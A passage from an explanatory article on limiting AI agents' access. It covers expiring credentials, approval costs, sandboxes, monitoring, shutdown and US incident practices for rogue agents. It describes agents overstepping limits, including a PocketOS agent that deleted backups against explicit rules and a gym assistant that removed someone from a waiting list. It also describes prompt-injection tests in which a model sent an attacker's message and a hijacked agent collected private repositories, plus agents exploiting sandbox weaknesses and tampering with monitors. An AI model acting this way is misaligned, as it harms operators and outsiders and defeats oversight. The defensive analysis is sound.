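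The researchers also gave a small language model, Qwen2 7B, a simulated email task. After the model sent an approved message, it received a fake delivery receipt containing an instruction to send another message to an outsider. The second message went out in all nine runs where the model still had permission to send, and in none of the three runs where the permission had expired. The model completed the original task in every run.

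The test covered only one task, and the agent never had a legitimate reason to send a second message. If it had, the system would have needed to distinguish the real request from the attacker's. The test does show why reviews alone aren't enough. The agent received the malicious instruction just after it finished using the permission, long before even a weekly review could have removed that permission.

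### When can expiring credentials replace reviews?

When a permission has an expiry date, it ends unless someone acts to keep it, so no administrator has to remove it. This makes a big difference because, as noted earlier, administrators have little reason to remove standing permissions that aren't causing complaints. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend replacing long-lived secrets with credentials that expire when a job ends.

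*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* shows how expiry times could depend on what a permission allows. It suggests weights of 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration, and sets the maximum lifetime as

maximum lifetime = 60 minutes ÷ weight

An agent could read for up to 60 minutes, write for up to 20 and perform administrative tasks for about 7 before having to request permission again. Each temporary permission would also draw on a budget that refills over time, and repeated requests or access close to a forbidden combination of permissions would use more of it.

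In the paper's simulated attack, an agent hijacked by prompt injection collects access to private code repositories one by one. It gets access to eight before its remaining budget is too small for another, and holds each for 11 to 18 minutes before the system revokes them all. The system also blocks its attempts to publish the code, because a fixed rule forbids combining untrusted input, private data and a public channel. The numbers are illustrative, so they don't show how well the system would work in practice. The budget limits how much the agent can read, but a disclosure can happen in seconds.

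Expiring credentials don't always remove the need for reviews, as the Perth agent's permission 12 shows. The rule that let the agent request ten-minute credentials to mark invoices as ready to pay did not itself expire, so the agent could still have requested one after the accounts department took over matching invoices in December. The head of purchasing had to revoke the rule in March.

A company does not need to review an agent's permissions periodically if three conditions hold. First, all the agent's access, including any right to request more, must end with the task. Second, any later access must depend on a new decision about a new task, because automatic renewal would turn temporary access back into standing access. Third, the agent must have no other way to gain access, such as a forgotten token in a file.

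Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority* describes a hypothetical case in which an employee, Emily, asks an AI assistant to get her access to a dashboard. She confirms the details, and the assistant receives permission to submit that one request. The permission expires if unused and can't be used for a different dashboard. After the task, the assistant has no remaining permission from Emily to review. The company still has to keep its rules about who can request dashboards up to date.

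These conditions are easiest to meet for an agent that exists for a single task. Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model* distinguishes such agents from long-lived services, which may handle many tasks. The Perth agent is a long-lived service because it has to check stock and read suppliers' emails every day. The company could give it a new credential each morning, which would limit how long a thief could use a stolen one. But someone would still have to check every few months whether the agent should get that credential at all.

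## What guards against misuse of access the agent needs?

An agent that pays invoices needs permission to make payments, so it can also make payments it shouldn't. For example, a supplier might send the same $480 invoice twice, first by email and then through its website, and the agent might pay both. The agent has a valid identity, the supplier is on the approved list and each payment is within the limit, so the policy decision point correctly allows both. The company couldn't prevent this by narrowing the agent's permissions, because it needs the agent to make payments like these.

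Other safeguards have to catch the mistake, limit its cost or help the company recover. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend several in their joint guidance, and each would deal with the second payment differently:

| Safeguard | Effect on the second payment |
|---|---|
| Human approval | A person may notice the repeated invoice number and refuse |
| Checking against another source | Software finds that the accounts already show the invoice as paid |
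| Limit on amounts or rates | The payment may go through, but the total loss has a ceiling |
| Monitoring | Staff may get an alert about two identical payments |
| Rollback | Staff can correct the accounts, but the money has left |
| Shutdown | The agent can't make a third payment |

NIST also expects organisations to combine safeguards. On 27 October 2026 it published ten tenets for managing agents' identities. They call for a person to get involved when the stakes rise, and for the system to record an agent's actions in a form the agent can't alter. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* quotes NIST's view that "guardrails alone are insufficient". NIST concedes that current technology doesn't fully meet every tenet.

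### When should a person approve an action?

The agencies want impact, likelihood and reversibility to decide which actions need approval, but they don't explain how to combine the three factors. One way is to estimate how much a review saves on average:

value of a review = (p × L × d) − c

Here p is the chance that the request is wrong, L is the irreversible loss, d is the share of wrong requests the reviewer would notice, and c is the cost of the reviewer's time.

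Suppose that 1% of the Perth restocking agent's orders are wrong, that a reviewer would notice half of those, and that each review costs $2 in staff time. If the company can't return the goods, reviewing a $340 order would save an average of $1.70, slightly less than the review costs. Reviewing a $2,000 order would be worthwhile because it would save an average of $10. But if the supplier accepts returns for a $20 fee, a review would save an average of only 10 cents, whatever the size of the order.

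The estimate is less useful for rare disasters. If losing a database would cost a company $1 million, even a 1-in-10,000 chance that a deletion is wrong would justify spending up to $50 on each review. Nobody can measure such a small chance reliably, and it would rise sharply if an attacker gained influence over the agent, so requiring approval for every such deletion is safer. The company should also count losses to people other than the agent's user, such as the person the gym assistant removed from a waiting list at no loss to its user, Andrew.

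The designers or operators who set the threshold will need help from people who know the consequences of an error. A programmer may not know that the bank can recall a payment only until 5 p.m.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has developed a framework for estimating how risky it is to automate a given cyber defence action. According to ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*, the lowest-risk actions often involve advising a person instead of changing a system directly. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, warned that more research is needed on how to prove that "low risk" actions really are low-risk. For example, an agent that blocks a seemingly unused network route might cut off a customer who connects through it once a month. He suggested that AI could help analyse traffic logs to show conclusively that an organisation knows every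 route its clients use.

### What does the approver need to see?

A person approving an agent's payment needs to know the recipient, the account number, the amount, which invoice the payment is for, and whether the company has already paid it. The message "The agent wants to use the payments tool. Allow?" gives none of these details, so the approver cannot judge the payment from it. If the account number has changed since the last payment, the approval request should show both numbers. It should also show where the instruction to pay came from, since an instruction from a colleague usually deserves more trust than one in a supplier's email.

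The agencies recommend that operators log much of this information, including which tools an agent used and what it retrieved, in a form people can read. They also want operators to flag where an agent's actions differed from what it said it would do. The same information would be even more useful to an approver before the agent acts.

The details in an approval message should come from the request itself, since an agent's summary may be wrong. For a payment, ordinary software can copy the recipient and amount from the request into the message. The approval should apply only to that exact request. The agencies recommend cryptographic signatures on authorised commands. If the approval system signed the approved payment, the payment service could detect any later change to the amount and refuse the payment.

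### Do people examine each request?

Users of one company's coding agent approved 93% of its permission prompts, but that rate alone doesn't show how well they judged the requests. If 7% of the requests were bad and the users rejected exactly those, they made no mistakes. If only 1% were bad, they must have rejected many good requests, and they may still have approved all the bad ones.

To measure how well people spot bad requests, researchers would have to know which ones are bad, for example by mixing test requests into ordinary work. The study by Wu and colleagues comes close to this. Its participants often shared data that they knew a task didn't need, though an accountant approving real payments might be more careful.

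Agents can also make far more requests than a person has time to read. In four weeks, coding agents asked to run about 1.28 million commands in response to about 132,000 user instructions, or nearly ten per instruction. These figures come from BeyondTrust, an identity-security company that sponsored an article summarised in Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟*. At that rate, a programmer who gave her agent 30 instructions a day would have to answer about 290 prompts if every command needed approval.

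The main objection to human approval is that people stop reading when nearly every request is harmless. This would lower d in the formula above for every request, including the dangerous ones. If the Perth reviewer noticed only 10% of wrong orders instead of half, reviewing a $2,000 order would prevent an average loss of $2, which is no more than the review costs. Adding approvals for trivial actions can make the important approvals less useful.

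### Fewer prompts, spending limits and automated screening

The simplest answer is to ask for approval less often. Progent and MiniScope both let a person approve a set of actions once instead of each action separately.

Removing confirmation prompts is risky if nothing replaces them. IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?* reports that the chief executive of PocketOS claimed an agent there had blanket permission to run deletion commands without a user's confirmation.

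Limits on amounts can replace some of the approval prompts. If the restocking agent places 60 orders a month and only the six above $500 need approval, the reviewer has 90% fewer orders to read and can examine each one properly. A monthly limit of $6,000 on the smaller orders would then cap what the agent could spend without approval. The company would have to accept that the agent might waste some of that money.

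Software can also decide which requests a person should see. The agencies suggest having a second agent check new tasks against policy before the first carries them out. They recommend layers of guardrails, from simple rules to machine-learning models that detect prohibited behaviour.

Screening software makes two kinds of errors, and both matter. Assume that a company's agents request 10,000 payments a month and that ten of these are wrong. If the screener flags 90% of the wrong payments and 2% of the correct ones, the result would be:

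| Type of payment | Total | Sent to a person | Paid without review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Correct | 9,990 | about 200 | about 9,790 |

A person would review about 209 payments instead of 10,000, and only one wrong payment would escape review. But only one in 23 flagged payments would be wrong, so a reviewer might start approving these out of habit too. A stricter screener would miss fewer wrong payments but flag more correct ones. Buyers therefore need to know the share of good requests a product flags by mistake, which a vendor leaves out if it publishes only the share of bad requests caught.

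These numbers hold only if the person notices every wrong payment among the 209. If she notices only two-thirds, three of the nine will still go through. The agencies recommend prioritizing reviews of cases where a guardrail was triggered or a person refused an action. Those reviews could show whether the screener keeps missing the same kind of mistake.

### The NCSC's advice on containing an agent

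It is impractical for people to approve most of an agent's actions, so an organisation also has to limit the damage from those that nobody reviews. In its interim advice of 20 August 2026, the NCSC told organisations to start by deciding how much autonomy an agent needs.

Heaton (2026), in *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own*, explains that the NCSC distinguishes three arrangements. In Heaton's description, a human-in-the-loop agent only makes suggestions, a human-on-the-loop agent acts with a person approving each step, and a human-out-of-the-loop agent acts entirely alone. Many engineers use "on the loop" differently, for a person who watches an agent and can intervene but doesn't approve each step. A company should therefore write down exactly what the person has to do. The more freely an agent acts, the stronger the NCSC wants the other controls to be.

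The most important guard is the sandbox, a closed environment that controls which files, programs and networks an agent can reach. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the NCSC recommends robust sandboxes for higher-risk deployments, whereas Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI* says the NCSC advises using one "always". The second version is stricter, but a basic sandbox is probably cheap enough for most organisations to comply.

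A sandbox should block every network connection that the organisation hasn't specifically allowed. An invoice agent might be able to reach only the accounting system and the bank's payment service. If it misread an invoice and tried to upload the company's accounts to a file-sharing site, the connection would fail. The sandbox wouldn't prevent a duplicate payment, because the agent has to be able to reach the bank.

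The NCSC also advises separating the place where the agent runs its actions from the supporting infrastructure and from the computers that run the model, where possible. Otherwise, a fault in one could affect all three. The NCSC warns that an agent may find weaknesses in its own sandbox, so organisations shouldn't rely on the sandbox alone. They also shouldn't rely solely on the safeguards that developers build into a model or agent framework.

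The NCSC wants organisations to count all of an agent's ways of getting access when they work out how much damage it could do. These include API keys, OAuth grants, authenticated sessions and SSH keys, which programs use to log in to other computers. For example, an agent that uses a browser in which an employee is logged in to the bank can probably reach the bank account, even if nobody gave the agent a password.

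### Rate limits and monitoring

The agencies recommend limits on an agent's use of resources, including ones that interrupt long-running tasks. A limit on how fast an agent can act also gives staff time to notice a problem. If an agent can make at most r payments an hour, each worth at most v, and staff take t hours to stop it, then

greatest possible loss = r × v × t

An agent limited to five payments an hour of up to $500 each could lose at most $10,000 in four hours, or $30,000 in a 12-hour night when nobody is watching. Halving the response time reduces the maximum loss as much as halving the rate limit, without slowing legitimate work. The company could also set a lower limit outside office hours.

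Harshil Parikh, a vice president at the software-security company Checkmarx, told Professional Security that deploying an agent is like taking on a user who "works nights and weekends and never asks permission". He said someone must be able to stop the agent immediately, "without a meeting". The NCSC similarly wants a named person to be responsible for an agent's operations, with real-time monitoring and the ability to intervene.

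Monitoring works better with more than one source. The agencies recommend several independent monitoring systems that compare agents' reports with system logs. In the duplicate-invoice case, the agent might report one payment while the bank's records showed two. Software that compared the report with the records could raise an alert. But if the agent reported both payments, its report would match the records and this check would find nothing.

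Organisations also have to protect the logs and be able to search them. The agencies warn that agents produce very large logs and that much of their content is repetitive. They recommend storing logs in ways that save space but keep the critical information.

Even excellent monitoring may detect a problem only after the damage is done. After incidents in tests of advanced AI models, Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, said that "relying on detection alone after the fact" would not be enough. He called for strong safeguards from the outset, real-time oversight and clear plans for responding to the unexpected.

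### Rollback and emergency shutdown

The agencies recommend keeping earlier versions of an agent so that an organisation can return to one that behaved well. This helps if a new model or a changed instruction caused the problem. Returning to an earlier version doesn't undo what the agent has already done, so the organisation also needs backups of its data, stored where the agent can't delete them. An agent at PocketOS deleted the company's backups.

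Some actions can't be undone. A company may never recover a mistaken payment, and it can't take back a confidential email that a stranger has read. Delaying an action can help by leaving time to cancel it. If the company holds its agent's payments until 4 p.m. and an accountant checks the list at 3 p.m., she can cancel a mistaken payment at no cost. This would slow payments, but few invoices need paying within minutes. The agencies advise organisations to put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency until security practices mature.

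The NCSC says organisations should be able to halt an agent's autonomous activity immediately, including by restricting its network access and its communication with the model where necessary. Cutting off the model prevents the agent from choosing new actions, but a script it has already started may keep running. Blocking network access stops that script from reaching other systems.

Shutting down one computer may not be enough to contain an agent, because the agent can use many tools and connected services. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that this problem was discussed at a NIST workshop on AI incidents in May 2026, which had more than 400 participants. They identified containment based on an agent's authorisations as needing more attention. For an invoice agent, this would mean blocking its access to the bank, the mailbox and the accounting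 system, as well as stopping the program that runs it.

People may also be too slow to do this by hand. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, workshop participants warned that agent failures could unfold faster than responders can react. Automatic shutdown would be faster, but it could leave work half-finished, such as an invoice the agent has marked as paid but not yet paid. The agencies suggest designing systems so that some functions keep working when others fail. The invoice agent might lose its ability to pay but still read and sort invoices.

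### The American practices for rogue agents

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for incidents in which AI agents act outside their instructions. The agencies use the official term "super intelligence" (SI) for AI. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, though the agencies say the practices may also apply to those that deploy such agents.

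NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines an "SI control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it. The PocketOS deletion would probably qualify, because the agent wrote that it had broken explicit rules. A contract leak caused by a prompt injection would not, because the attacker's text counts as an instruction. The duplicate payment probably wouldn't qualify either, because the agent was doing what the company had asked, but badly.

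This distinction may be hard to apply during an incident. The BeyondTrust article argues that investigators often don't know an agent's intent at first and have only its identity, permissions and record of actions. They would need to stop an agent sending out confidential files whether or not an attacker had told it to. The distinction matters more afterwards, when the organisation decides whether to change how it trains the agent or how it filters untrusted text.

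NIST, NSA and CISA advise organisations to limit agents' access to what their tasks require, discard infrastructure after one use where possible, and send any necessary network traffic through a monitored gateway. They tell organisations to expect agents to "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". They also advise organisations to write a policy for responding to particular scenarios, use software to enforce it automatically, and run drills.

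According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, organisations should start or resume training, tests or deployments only if senior leaders are satisfied with the level of risk. They can detect agents that have left their intended boundaries by placing "canaries", decoys that no agent should have reason to touch. Shutdown policies should also cover cases where a monitor fails or someone tampers with it. For example, an organisation might pause an agent as soon as its monitor stops reporting, even if there is no sign of wrongdoing by the agent.

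National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes how to respond once an incident occurs. The organisation should automatically shut down the affected runs, pause similar agents and preserve the evidence, including refused requests, which can show what an agent was trying to do. Logs are especially important because an agent may behave differently when investigators try to reproduce the incident. The organisation should also cross-check the key facts using models from a different family than the one involved, and have people verify them.

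Before restarting the agent, the organisation rebuilds its systems from versions it has verified and tests its monitors, network limits and shutdown mechanisms. It should also check that the new controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying the agent's actions. If the agent was still in training, the organisation has to make sure its recovery procedure doesn't reinforce the bad behaviour or teach the agent to behave badly in ways that are harder to detect.

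The joint guidance came out more than five months before the American practices, so National Law Review is wrong to call the American document the first government effort to advise designers and deployers on reducing the risks of agents. The American practices are more detailed, however, about what to do after an agent has escaped its limits.

NIST also plans to update its general guidance on incident response. One part would cover cyber security incidents that involve AI systems, and a possible second part would cover misuse, malfunctions and other unintended actions. The second part could be more useful for ordinary mistakes like the duplicate payment, which involve neither a break-in nor an agent defying its operator.

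### Revoking an agent's credentials

The practices call for revoking the credentials that an agent accessed during an incident, which may include some that nobody assigned to it, like the token at PocketOS. If an organisation revoked only the agent's own key, the agent, or anyone who obtained the other credentials from it, could still use them.

It is safer to stop the agent and block its right to request credentials before revoking every credential it held or could have read. If the organisation revokes a short-lived credential while the agent is still running, the agent may request another. Staff should record how the agent used each credential before they rebuild the system. They must also give new credentials to any other programs that relied on the old ones, or legitimate work will stop. As after a review of permissions, staff should then test that each service refuses the old credentials.

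The practices refer to a separate CISA and NIST report on protecting identity tokens, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. Participants in NIST's May workshop had identified credential revocation as another area needing more attention.

Revocation is harder when the credential belongs to someone else. The BeyondTrust article describes how OpenCode told some users of its hosted service that their keys for outside providers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, had been exposed. OpenCode said 1.4% of users were affected. Some users reported unauthorised charges ranging from hundreds of dollars to $1,700 in a single night. Only the provider that issued a key could cancel it, at the account holder's request, and the account holder might not know about the leak. An organisation whose agent has read other people's keys therefore needs to tell the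 owners quickly.

### Do the practices neglect victims?

In an opinion article published on 3 December, *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) criticised the practices for leaving victims dangerously exposed. The practices do include some help for victims. Under them, organisations should set up channels for outsiders to report incidents and notify everyone whose systems their agents compromised, even if those systems were not the final target. They should also share timelines and transcripts with the victims' own response teams.

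Parnes's criticism is still reasonable, because all of this depends on the organisation whose agent caused the harm noticing the incident, identifying the victims and deciding to contact them. The practices are also voluntary. During a delay like the one before OpenAI notified Services Australia, a victim can't replace stolen keys or look for altered files unless it discovers the breach itself.

The NCSC's August advice asks organisations to make it as easy as possible for others to identify traffic from their agents. If an agent's requests carried the operator's name and an emergency contact, a website owner who noticed something strange could call the operator directly. This would have helped the gym, but it works only if the operator identifies its agent honestly and answers the phone.

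According to National Law Review, the practices will probably also become a benchmark for judging whether a company designed and deployed its AI reasonably. A victim might then cite them in a negligence claim, as with the joint guidance. Congress is also considering a bill that would require large AI suppliers to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours, but this would help victims only if someone shared the reports with them.
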